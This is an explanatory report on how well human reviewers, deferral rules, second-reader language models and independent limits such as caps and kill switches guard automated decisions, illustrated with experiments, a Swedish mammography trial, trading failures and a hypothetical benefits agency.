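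The researchers had 528 members of the public do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then trained models to predict performance on these tasks. The "generic" version's inputs included gender and nationality, which the "fair" version left out. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one version. Professionals earned more if the person they chose did more sums or repaid more money. The researchers warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

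The professionals followed the fair and generic advice equally often, but did not follow either very often. Even when the model's advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

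The advice still changed who got chosen. Without it, the professionals somewhat favoured women, but those who saw advice from the generic model, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women. Advice from the fair model removed the gender gap but not the bias over nationality. Reviewers can reject much of a model's advice, including good advice, and still be influenced by its bias, so a low rate of agreement is poor evidence that they are filtering that bias out.

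The experiment tested only one remedy, changing the model. In interviews afterwards, some professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends guidance and feedback of this kind, but nobody has shown that they would have worked here.

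A University of Washington experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), found much stronger agreement. The researchers recruited 528 people in the United States online. Each had four minutes to read five CVs for a job and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White men, and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with similar qualifications. The fifth was unqualified, which let the researchers discard answers from inattentive participants. Participants made their first choice without advice and then saw simulated AI recommendations with different amounts of racial bias.

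The table shows results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner. Participants had to pick an unequal number from the two main groups, so the last column shows how often they picked more White candidates.

| Simulated advice | How often the advice favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
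| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants matched moderate bias in the advice almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. Even among those who rated the advice as low quality, severe bias against White candidates for high-status jobs reduced the chance of favouring these candidates by about 45 percentage points.

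Before choosing, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Some employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking the test first seemed to shift choices away from the usual stereotypes by about 13%. The overall pattern was statistically significant but none of the individual comparisons was, so this is weak evidence that the test works as a remedy. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

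The design may exaggerate how much people defer when the choice matters. The four main candidates were about equally qualified, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a weaker candidate, and could have used it to break a tie. The simulated system also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment did not test whether people would catch an obvious mistake. But equally qualified applicants are common in real hiring, and a biased tie-breaker would still harm many people. A recruiter who sees one reasonable-looking shortlist at a time may never notice the bias.

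### Policies that assume review works

Many laws rely on a human reviewer. Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies rely on.

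Green also argues that a nominal reviewer can make a bad system easier to defend. When a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the software's suppliers and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation. The chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have checked the match, but they had not chosen the software.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable, how much discretion the decision needs, and whether the algorithm is accurate and open to inspection. If staff are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would test how people and the algorithm perform together, first in experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected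 body would have to approve the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process, in which city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

At the invented agency, this would mean measuring which suspensions the clerk lifts before any real claimant loses a payment. If the clerk did no better than chance, the agency would have to improve the review or abandon the plan. The effort would be modest compared with the harm from thousands of wrong suspensions a year, but it might be hard to justify for a tool that only sorts post.

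The proposal is weaker on what to do when evidence is missing. For decisions that need a lot of discretion, Green would normally leave people to decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them. But people deciding alone make mistakes too, and most of the bail judges who overrode risk scores did worse than the scores. A fair test would compare staff alone, the algorithm alone and the two together.

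The EDPS reaches a similar view of badly planned oversight and lists 12 assumptions that organisations should not make:

| Mistaken assumption | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The system will operate in the conditions its designers expected | Real conditions differ, as when road markings are missing |
| It will pass unusual cases to a person | It may not recognise them, or may have no way to pass them on |
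| Automation does not influence human judgement | A recommendation affects which options people consider |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | The person may simply accept the output |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | They may fear the consequences or feel unqualified |
| People and machines work better together | The result can combine human bias with a machine's inflexibility |
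| Reviewers have the means to override the system | The controls may be slow or confusing |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | A plausible explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing |
| Oversight can make up for a system's defects | Subtle errors can escape even trained staff |
| Reviewers know what to do | Their employer may never have explained when to intervene |
| Reviewers are able to do the task | They may be tired, distracted or short of time |
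| Reviewers' intentions fit the role | Targets may matter more to them than fairness |

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different help. Advisers could change a jobseeker's group, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

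Some of the EDPS's examples are weaker. It illustrates reviewers' lack of authority with the algorithm that set British exam grades in 2020, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The advisers had no power to alter the algorithm, but they were not checking individual students' grades. The EDPS also reports that Spanish police followed an algorithm's assessment of domestic violence risk in 95% of cases, but that figure alone does not show that they deferred too readily.

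### Where review improved results

Much of this evidence comes from reviewers who worked in poor conditions. Participants in the Washington experiment had four minutes and almost no information to distinguish the candidates. Poland's advisers were overworked, and some were not free to disagree. Their failures do not show that a reviewer with time, useful information and real authority would fail too.

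Some reviewers have done better. Green cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors. The social workers and the Chinese loan officers described earlier also did well with a model's advice. Both groups had information that the model lacked and time to discuss it.

In experiments that Green cites, people made better use of an algorithm when they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Some radiologists already work this way. Deciding first gives the reviewer an independent opinion to compare with the algorithm's suggestion, and gives the organisation a record of how often reviewers change their decisions after seeing it.

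Training reviewers helps more if it shows them the system's failures. The EDPS cites research in which people who had seen a system fail during training showed less automation bias afterwards. But training does not eliminate the bias, as Green notes, and neither do explicit instructions to check the output.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, simple explanations attached to wrong recommendations made their choice of antidepressants less accurate. But explanations helped the loan evaluators in the experiment described earlier. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that may explain some of the difference. In that analysis, explanations reduced overreliance when checking them was easier than doing the task unaided and people had a reason to make the effort. The invented clerk could easily check a note that reads "income: £12,500, from payslip, page 2",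 but not a list of 40 weighted factors.

Green doubts that better design can fully solve the problem. People still struggle to check a system that usually predicts better than they do, and good review cannot justify a system that should not exist, such as one that violates people's rights no matter how accurate it is. These are sound reasons not to use a reviewer to excuse a bad model, but weaker reasons to give up on reviewing the document reader, because comparing an income with a payslip requires no prediction.

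The invented agency could apply these findings by having the clerk read the payslip and record an opinion before seeing the score. But if the clerk saw only flagged claims, receiving a file would reveal the flag. DWP deals with this by mixing in control cases. Adding one unflagged claim for every ten flagged ones would mean about 730 more reviews a year, or 365 hours at half an hour each. The clerk could still guess that most files had a flag. An equal mix would hide the flag completely but double the work.

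The agency could also test the clerk with planted errors. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, inserting images of fictional weapons among the real bags and telling the screeners at once whether they found them. The agency could plant 100 invented claims with misread payslips over a year. If the clerk caught 60, the share of such errors the clerk catches in general would probably be between 50% and 70%. The agency would learn nothing about kinds of error it had not thought to plant, and a clerk who caught every misread payslip might still miss claims linked to the wrong person.

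## Sending selected cases to a second reader

The hypothetical agency's clerk has less than 14 minutes for each of about 7,300 flags, which is too little for a proper review. The agency could allow more time for each claim if it reviewed fewer of them. One way to do this is deferral, in which the chain acts automatically on some cases and passes the rest to a person or another model.

### When a review is worth its cost

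Suppose the scorer gives each claim a probability p of being ineligible. A wrong suspension costs £2,000, including the harm to the claimant. Paying an ineligible claim costs £1,000, and a review costs £50. If the agency pays automatically, its expected loss is 1,000p. If it suspends automatically, its expected loss is 2,000(1 − p). If it sends the claim to a reviewer who is always right, it loses only the £50.

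The agency should act automatically only when the expected loss from doing so is below the cost of a review. It should therefore pay when 1,000p is below 50 (p below 5%) and suspend when 2,000(1 − p) is below 50 (p above 97.5%). It should send all other cases to the reviewer.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer errs in a share e of cases, the expected loss from a review is

50 + e[1,000p + 2,000(1 − p)].

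With an error rate of 10%, this comes to 250 − 100p. Paying automatically is now better when 1,000p is less than 250 − 100p, which means p is below about 23%. Suspending is now better when 2,000(1 − p) is less than 250 − 100p, which means p is above about 92%.

| Reviewer's error rate | Pay automatically below | Suspend automatically above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 97.5% |
| 10% | 23% | 92% |
| 30% | 50% | 79% |
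| 40% | 61% | 72% |

Fewer claims are worth sending to a less accurate reviewer because each review can lead to a wrong decision. For a claim with a 10% chance of being ineligible, paying automatically has an expected loss of £100. Sending it to the reviewer who errs in 10% of cases has an expected loss of £240, mostly because the reviewer might suspend a claimant who is entitled to the money. If the reviewer errs in more than about 46% of cases, no claim is worth reviewing.

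This is also a reason to improve the reviews. Suppose a longer review costs £100 but cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%. For a claim with a 50% chance of being ineligible, the expected loss falls from £200 to £130.

At these costs, the agency's present rule is bad. Of its 7,300 flagged claims, 5,700 are eligible, so suspending them all would cost £11.4 million if nobody lifted a suspension. Ignoring every flag would cost £1.6 million. Sending every flag to the reviewer who errs in 10% of cases would cost slightly more, about £1.67 million, so that reviewer is useful only if the agency can pick out the claims with more than a 23% chance of being ineligible. This ranking depends on the invented costs and leaves out the possibility that ignoring flags would encourage false claims.

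The rule also needs well-calibrated scores, which match the true probabilities. *ConfTriage* (2026) describes a system in which a language model assesses lung nodules and passes uncertain cases to a specialist model. It proves that the extra loss from imperfect deferral has an upper limit, which is lower when the language model's probabilities are closer to the true ones.

An agency might still want a person to decide every suspension, for legal reasons or out of fairness. For a claim at 97%, the expected loss is £60 with an automatic suspension and £153 with a review, so having a person decide adds £93.

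### Learning where the reviewer is strong

The calculation assumes that the reviewer is equally reliable on every claim. Early research on models that can decline to predict, which began with a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, similarly gave every declined case the same cost. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed "learning to defer", which trains a model to reduce the errors of the whole system. In symbols, training minimises

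Σ [(1 − sᵢ) L(yᵢ, mᵢ) + sᵢ L(yᵢ, dᵢ)],

where mᵢ is the model's prediction for case i, dᵢ is the reviewer's decision, L is the penalty for an error, and sᵢ is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it does not.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at detecting a type of skin cancer that lacks pigment. If referrals depended only on the model's uncertainty, these cases would go to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting this cancer, the system does better when the model makes the prediction.

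Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, if all errors are equally bad and reviews are free, the best rule is to defer when the reviewer is at least as likely as the model to be right about a case with those inputs. They also show why the model should learn its task and the deferral rule together. A simple model may be unable to fit two groups of cases at once. If the reviewer is excellent on the larger group, the model should specialise in the smaller one, even though this lowers its accuracy when tested alone.

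Suppose the invented clerk errs on 2% of claims from employees with payslips but on 30% of claims from self-employed people, whose accounts are harder to read. For a claim scored at 40%, a review has an expected loss of £82 for an employee and £530 for a self-employed person. Paying either claim automatically has an expected loss of £400, so the agency should review the employee's claim and pay the self-employed person's without review.

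At a score of 85%, the same reasoning has a harsher result: the employee gets a review, but the agency suspends the self-employed person without one. Madras and colleagues recommend deferring fewer cases from a group if the reviewer is biased against it. This protects the group from the reviewer's bias, but fewer of its members get a human check. Teaching the clerk to read accounts would be fairer, and the agency can at least use the calculation to see where training would help.

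Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated reviewers. Madras and colleagues simulated accurate, biased and inconsistent reviewers, and found that learning to defer made the combined system more accurate or fairer. Mozannar and Sontag used some real human labels for images, but their chest X-ray experiment used synthetic experts. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites later work that extends the approach to several experts and to limits on workload. To use this approach, an agency would need records of its own clerks' decisions on claims whose true status it had established.

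### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. To use it, the invented agency would take past claims that it had fully investigated and had not used to train the scorer. It would look up the probability the scorer gave to the correct answer for each claim, and find the level that 90% of the claims reached. If that level were 20%, the set for a new claim would contain every answer to which the scorer gave a probability of at least 20%.

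If a claim has a 5% chance of being ineligible, only the answer "eligible" remains, so the agency pays it. At 90%, only "ineligible" remains. At 35%, both answers remain, so the claim goes to the clerk.

With a small correction for sample size, the method guarantees that the set will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time on average. This holds even for a poor model, though a poor model will produce more sets with both answers. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the old and new claims were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from one population meet this condition. If many claimants become delivery couriers after the agency sets the level, the guarantee no longer holds.

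A procedure can also meet an average guarantee while making serious errors. Since 98% of the agency's claims are eligible, a procedure that always answered "eligible" would meet it. Developers can avoid this by setting a separate level for each class, but the guarantee still may not hold for every subgroup or for the specific claims the chain acts on.

*A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) reports a method with coverage of about 90%, but 72.7% of its predictions named both possible outcomes and so could not be wrong. All the errors were therefore among the 27.3% that named one outcome. If coverage was exactly 90%, about 37% of those predictions were wrong.

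A related method can identify unfamiliar cases. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis model that compares each patient's data with earlier examples and labels a poor match "indeterminate". The model gave this label to about 20% of the time periods it assessed for patients without sepsis and 8% of those for patients with it. At a second hospital, it produced 78% fewer false alarms in the emergency department and 86% fewer in intensive care than a standard neural network. The two models also differed in other ways, so these gains were not all due to deferral. The researchers acknowledged that it was unclear what staff should do with an indeterminate case.

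Recalibrating for a new population requires confirmed local cases. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) examines whether a trial sample contains enough of these cases for people to be released safely without review. In a random sample of 1,000 of the agency's claims, only about 20 would be ineligible. Even if the chain paid none of those 20, it could still be paying as many as 14% of ineligible claims overall.

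### Cases that look ordinary

All of these methods use the model's inputs to decide whether to defer. If two claims have the same inputs, the chain will treat them the same way, even if one claimant has been in hospital and the other has been working secretly. This is the broken-leg problem again. A model that lacks the decisive fact also lacks the information it needs to identify the case as one to defer.

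False inputs cause the same problem. If the document reader misreads a monthly income of £1,250 as £12,500, the score may be so high that the chain suspends the claim without review. A check for unfamiliar data might catch an income that large. It would probably miss a claim linked to the wrong person, because the stranger's records are normal.

Learning to defer helps a little. If clerks often find a good explanation for missing payslips, the model can learn to send every such claim to them, but only if clerks have already reviewed some of these claims.

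Improving a model does not necessarily help it find the cases it misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For cancers diagnosed between screenings, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. Some of those tumours may not have been visible at screening, in which case no model could have found them from the image.

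Random referral is a partial remedy. The agency would send some claims to a clerk regardless of their scores, as DWP does with low-risk requests for advances. Suppose the chain automatically suspends 500 claims with scores above 92%, and a clerk fully investigates 100 of them, picked at random, before the suspensions take effect. If the scores are right, fewer than eight of the 100 should be eligible. If the clerk finds 15, the scores are too high, and the files may show why. If several of the 15 claimants had been in hospital, the agency could add a question about hospital stays.

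The sample protects few people directly. If the agency reviewed 2% of its 93,500 unflagged claims, it would spend about £93,500 and find only about eight of the 400 ineligible claims among them. The clerk also has to check information that the scorer didn't have, for instance by phoning the claimant.

### A narrow score in breast screening

A large Swedish trial shows how well a narrow model can work when it determines only how much human review a case gets. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to AI-supported screening.

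In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas on the image.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
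| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers are diagnosed after a clear screening, either before the next one or within two years. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. The 44% reduction in readings comes from an earlier analysis, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

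The 12% difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment of tumours that would never have caused illness. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that the least aggressive kind of pre-invasive cancer did not become more common. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel takes this pattern as a sign of real benefit, though longer follow-up will give better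 evidence.

It helped that the first radiologist still looked at every image, including those the program had rated harmless, and that the 342 examinations left without a score by a software failure went through the standard procedure. At the invented agency, by contrast, a flag stops a payment before anyone has looked at the claim.

The radiologists also exercised judgement. They could see the risk score from the start. The designers hoped this would make them more alert to cancer in high-risk images and less prone to false alarms in low-risk ones. But they were told to read the image before turning on the program's marks. They were also told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false positive, yet they recalled only 38.9% of the women in that group. Most of the radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and they could take a difficult case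 to a meeting of two colleagues.

Breast screening also has unusually good feedback, because tissue samples confirm cancers and a regional registry records those that screening missed. The agency, by contrast, may never discover that it paid an ineligible claim. A suspension also stops someone's income at once, whereas a recall from screening leads to further tests.

The trial compared two complete procedures, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the allocation of readers and how much from the marks. It used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, in a country with a low recall rate, so other places may need different thresholds. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when British researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the new data differed enough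 to require recalibration.

### Language models as second readers

A general-purpose language model could act as the second reader and supply context that a narrow model lacks. At the invented agency, it might find a hospital letter in the file that explains why a claimant sent no payslips.

Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, tested this idea on sepsis alerts. Their narrow model used measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results. When its score fell in the uncertain range of 0.5 to 0.75, a language model searched the doctors' and nurses' notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. A separate calculation turned these signs into a ranked list of diagnoses, which helped determine whether to raise an alert.

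In records of 1,746 emergency visits, the share of alerts that were right rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity hardly changed, going from 72.9% to 72.1%. The results were similar when the researchers ran the system live on 754 visits. A language model that used only the notes to look for sepsis did much worse, with a sensitivity of 34.4%. The combination worked because the notes contained information that the narrow model did not have. But scores above 0.75 triggered an alert without a second reading, so the system could not correct the narrow model's most confident false alarms.

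A language model that sees only the same material adds much less. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares language models with "decision models", which choose among fixed answers and give each a probability. Both graded the same essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. On 84 of the most confident errors made by a decision model called Jev, three language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

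Human graders had disagreed about many of these items, so some of the "errors" may be matters of opinion. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to one of these language models often cut the cost by more than half, but it improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single model.

Adding more language models does not solve the problem either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth as

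n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right on about 92% of one set of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them worth only 1.4 judges. The formula measures how much evidence their agreement provides, not how accurate they are. In the same test, a mixed panel of 11 stronger and weaker models was worth 3.8 judges, yet its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models.

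Shared errors affect the deferral rule because the rule depends on the reviewer's error rate on the cases it receives. Suppose a language model errs on 5% of the agency's claims overall but on 40% of those that are hard for the scorer. Even if its reviews were free, the agency should send it only claims with scores between 57% and 75%. If the agency used the supplier's overall accuracy figure instead, it would send claims from a much wider range.

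A language model can also check decisions that people have made. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) reports that language models caught mistakes researchers had made when choosing studies for a review. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, tested a similar check in 39,849 visits to clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. A language model read the clinician's notes during each visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to read a red warning before continuing, but made every decision themselves. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which supplied the model.

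Better decisions did not lead to measurably better health in a later randomised trial of the tool, which covered more than 9,600 patients. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports no significant change in short-term outcomes. According to ReachMD, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. Because treatment rarely failed in either group, the trial had little room to show an improvement.

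A language model's assessment can also lead a reviewer to abandon a correct decision, even when the reviewer decides first. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), throat specialists classified patients' conditions, then saw an assessment from a language model that analyses sound. Their accuracy improved overall. But when the model was wrong, 23.5% of the clinicians who had been right switched to its wrong answer. When the model's answer matched a correct first answer, only 5.1% changed it.

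The invented agency could give the language model the whole file for each flagged claim and ask it to find any document that contradicts the flag, with the page number. If the model found one, the claim would go to a clerk before the agency stopped any payment. The clerk could check a hospital letter in a minute. If the model found nothing, the agency should not treat that as confirmation of the flag, because the model may have repeated the scorer's mistake. Before relying on the model, the agency should test it on several hundred flags known to be wrong and count how many it catches.

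## Limits, audits and appeals that do not depend on the model

A clerk or a second reader protects a claimant only if they judge the claim better than the scorer did. The invented agency can also set independent limits, which restrict what the chain may do regardless of what its models output. For example, if the agency can't stop a payment until 14 days after a warning letter, the claimant has time to respond even if the reader, the scorer and the clerk are all wrong about the claim.

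### Guards around a learned model

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, take this idea from the engineering of aircraft, railways and other dangerous machinery. Such systems may have to fail less than once in a billion uses. Testing alone cannot establish a rate that low, so engineers also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the parts work. Nobody understands a trained model that well, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding it with simpler components, called guards, that check its actions as it runs and step in when an action breaks a safety rule. If engineers can show that the guards work, they need little trust in the model to judge the whole system safe.

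One example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A model flies the aircraft, but a navigation system tracks its position and a guidance system takes over at the boundary, and neither of these systems uses machine learning.

A self-driving car is harder to guard. Checking whether a manoeuvre is safe requires the positions of pedestrians, and usually only a learned model can work those out from the car's sensors. If the model misses a pedestrian, a dangerous manoeuvre will pass even a perfect check. Designers can add a simple emergency brake that does not depend on the model, but it only helps avoid hitting something in front, which is one of many hazards, and a brake that reacts too readily makes the car less useful. Sometimes designers can change the task instead, for example by running a shuttle bus on its own fenced track so that it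 does not need to recognise other traffic.

The invented agency can limit the number of suspensions a day with only a counter. To enforce a rule against suspending anyone in hospital, it needs a way to find the hospital letter. If it uses its document reader for that, a blurred scan can make both the reader and the rule fail. The most dependable limits use facts that the agency can establish without interpreting a document, such as dates, counts and whether a letter went out.

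### Two failures in American share trading

Financial markets have the longest experience of putting limits around fast automated decisions. Two failures shaped the present American rules.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, share prices fell and recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. The two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September:

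1. At 2:32 pm, an investment firm began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.
2. High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts, then began to sell them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.
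3. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although there were few lasting buyers.
4. At 2:45:28 pm, the futures exchange's own safeguard paused trading for five seconds. The price stabilised and then rose.
5. Many firms that trade individual shares had meanwhile withdrawn, some because their systems had paused automatically. Orders to sell met placeholder bids as low as a cent. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

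The pause worked without anyone having to decide who was at fault. The futures exchange disputed how much the large seller was to blame, and a British trader later admitted to placing deceptive orders that day, but the selling program ran as its owner had set it up.

The failure at Knight Capital, a large American broker, began with a mistake in installing software. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight put new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers in July 2012 and missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old trading function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A later change had removed the function's check for whether an order was complete.

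When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, but this switched on the old function there too. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades. The firm lost more than $460 million.

A guard could have stopped this without predicting share prices, by comparing the number of shares customers had ordered with the number the router was trading. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected it to the system that sent the orders. Its systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them.

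### Price bands, halts and kill switches

American markets now have several layers of control:

| Control | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Price band for one share | 5% from the average price of the past five minutes for large companies, 10% for most others | Blocks trades outside the band, and pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds |
| Market-wide halt | S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close | Stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it is after 3:25 pm |
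| Market-wide closure | S&P 500 falls 20% | Stops trading for the rest of the day |
| Pre-trade limit | Each broker sets its own credit or capital limits | Blocks an order before it reaches the exchange |
| Kill switch | The firm or exchange sets the trigger | Cancels outstanding orders and blocks new ones |

The bands are wider for shares priced at $3 or less, and for large companies near the end of the day. The SEC adopted the rule on pre-trade limits before Knight's failure and fined the firm $12 million for breaking it. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch.

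These controls can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, the price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Traders could not value a fund when some of the shares it held were not trading, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth. A halt can also encourage the selling it is meant to reduce, because people who expect a halt hurry to sell before it starts. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide halts for when the market fell by 5% and 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the system.

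The American halts in March 2020 went better. The 7% halt took effect on four days, and a review by the exchanges and other market participants concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. However, the exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody could observe the same days without halts. China's two thresholds were also close together, so when trading resumed after the first halt, a small further fall was enough to close the market for the day.

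### Limits for decisions about people

The invented agency could start by capping suspensions at 50 people a day. Its chain raises about 7,300 flags a year, or 29 per working day. If claims arrive evenly, chance alone would hardly ever push the daily number above 50. If the chain reached the cap, the agency would stop all further suspensions until somebody had found out why.

Suppose a faulty update makes the document reader misread every income. The chain handles about 400 claims a day, and the scorer flags 60% of claims with a misread income, so about 240 people a day would lose their payments. If the agency took a week to notice, 1,200 people would lose payments without the cap, compared with 50 with it. But the cap doesn't prevent ordinary errors, because the 29 suspensions on a normal day, about 23 of which are wrong, fall below it.

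A cap can also turn a large rollout into a series of small ones. If HMRC had paused its Child Benefit checks after the first 1,000 suspensions and waited for the results, it would probably have seen that far fewer claimants were ineligible than in its pilot.

Waiting before suspending payments reduces the harm from ordinary errors. In the earlier example, wrong suspensions cost eligible people about 108,000 days of payment a year, and those caused by the scorer lasted 14 days on average. If the agency gave 14 days' notice, corrected mistakes as quickly as before, and took exactly the average time on every case, the scorer's errors would cost nobody any income and the total would fall to about 29,000 days. Some cases take longer than average, so the actual gain would be smaller.

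The delay also means paying 1,600 ineligible claimants for two more weeks. At £100 a week each, that costs £320,000 if the agency recovers none of it, or about £4 for each day of lost payment that the delay prevents. A delay is worth more when it comes before an effect that nobody can reverse. Even if the agency later repays a missed benefit, it cannot undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

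The agency could also require two sources of data before suspending anyone. Suppose a second source confirms 80% of correct flags and 10% of wrong ones. Wrong suspensions would fall from 5,700 to 570 and correct ones from 1,600 to 1,280, so 69% of suspensions would be right instead of 22%. The sources' errors must be independent, though. If the second source confirmed half of the wrong flags, only 31% of suspensions would be right. Two databases also count as one source if the agency uses the same mistaken link to find the claimant in both.

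Finally, the agency needs its own kill switch that stops suspensions while payments continue. Knight's staff made things worse by trying to repair the system while it was running. A clerk who suspects a fault should be able to use the switch without knowing the cause.

### Amsterdam's trial of Smart Check

Limits reduce the harm from a chain already in use, while a trial run can show whether an agency should use the chain at all. Amsterdam's test of a welfare model came close to the kind of testing Green proposes.

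In Amsterdam, a caseworker normally decides which welfare applications need investigation, and more than half of the investigations find no wrongdoing. The city designed a model called Smart Check to make that choice, hoping to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

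The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model scored each application on 15 features, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its method let staff see how each feature affected the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the case deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

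A council of benefit recipients and advocates opposed the project. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead in two stages.

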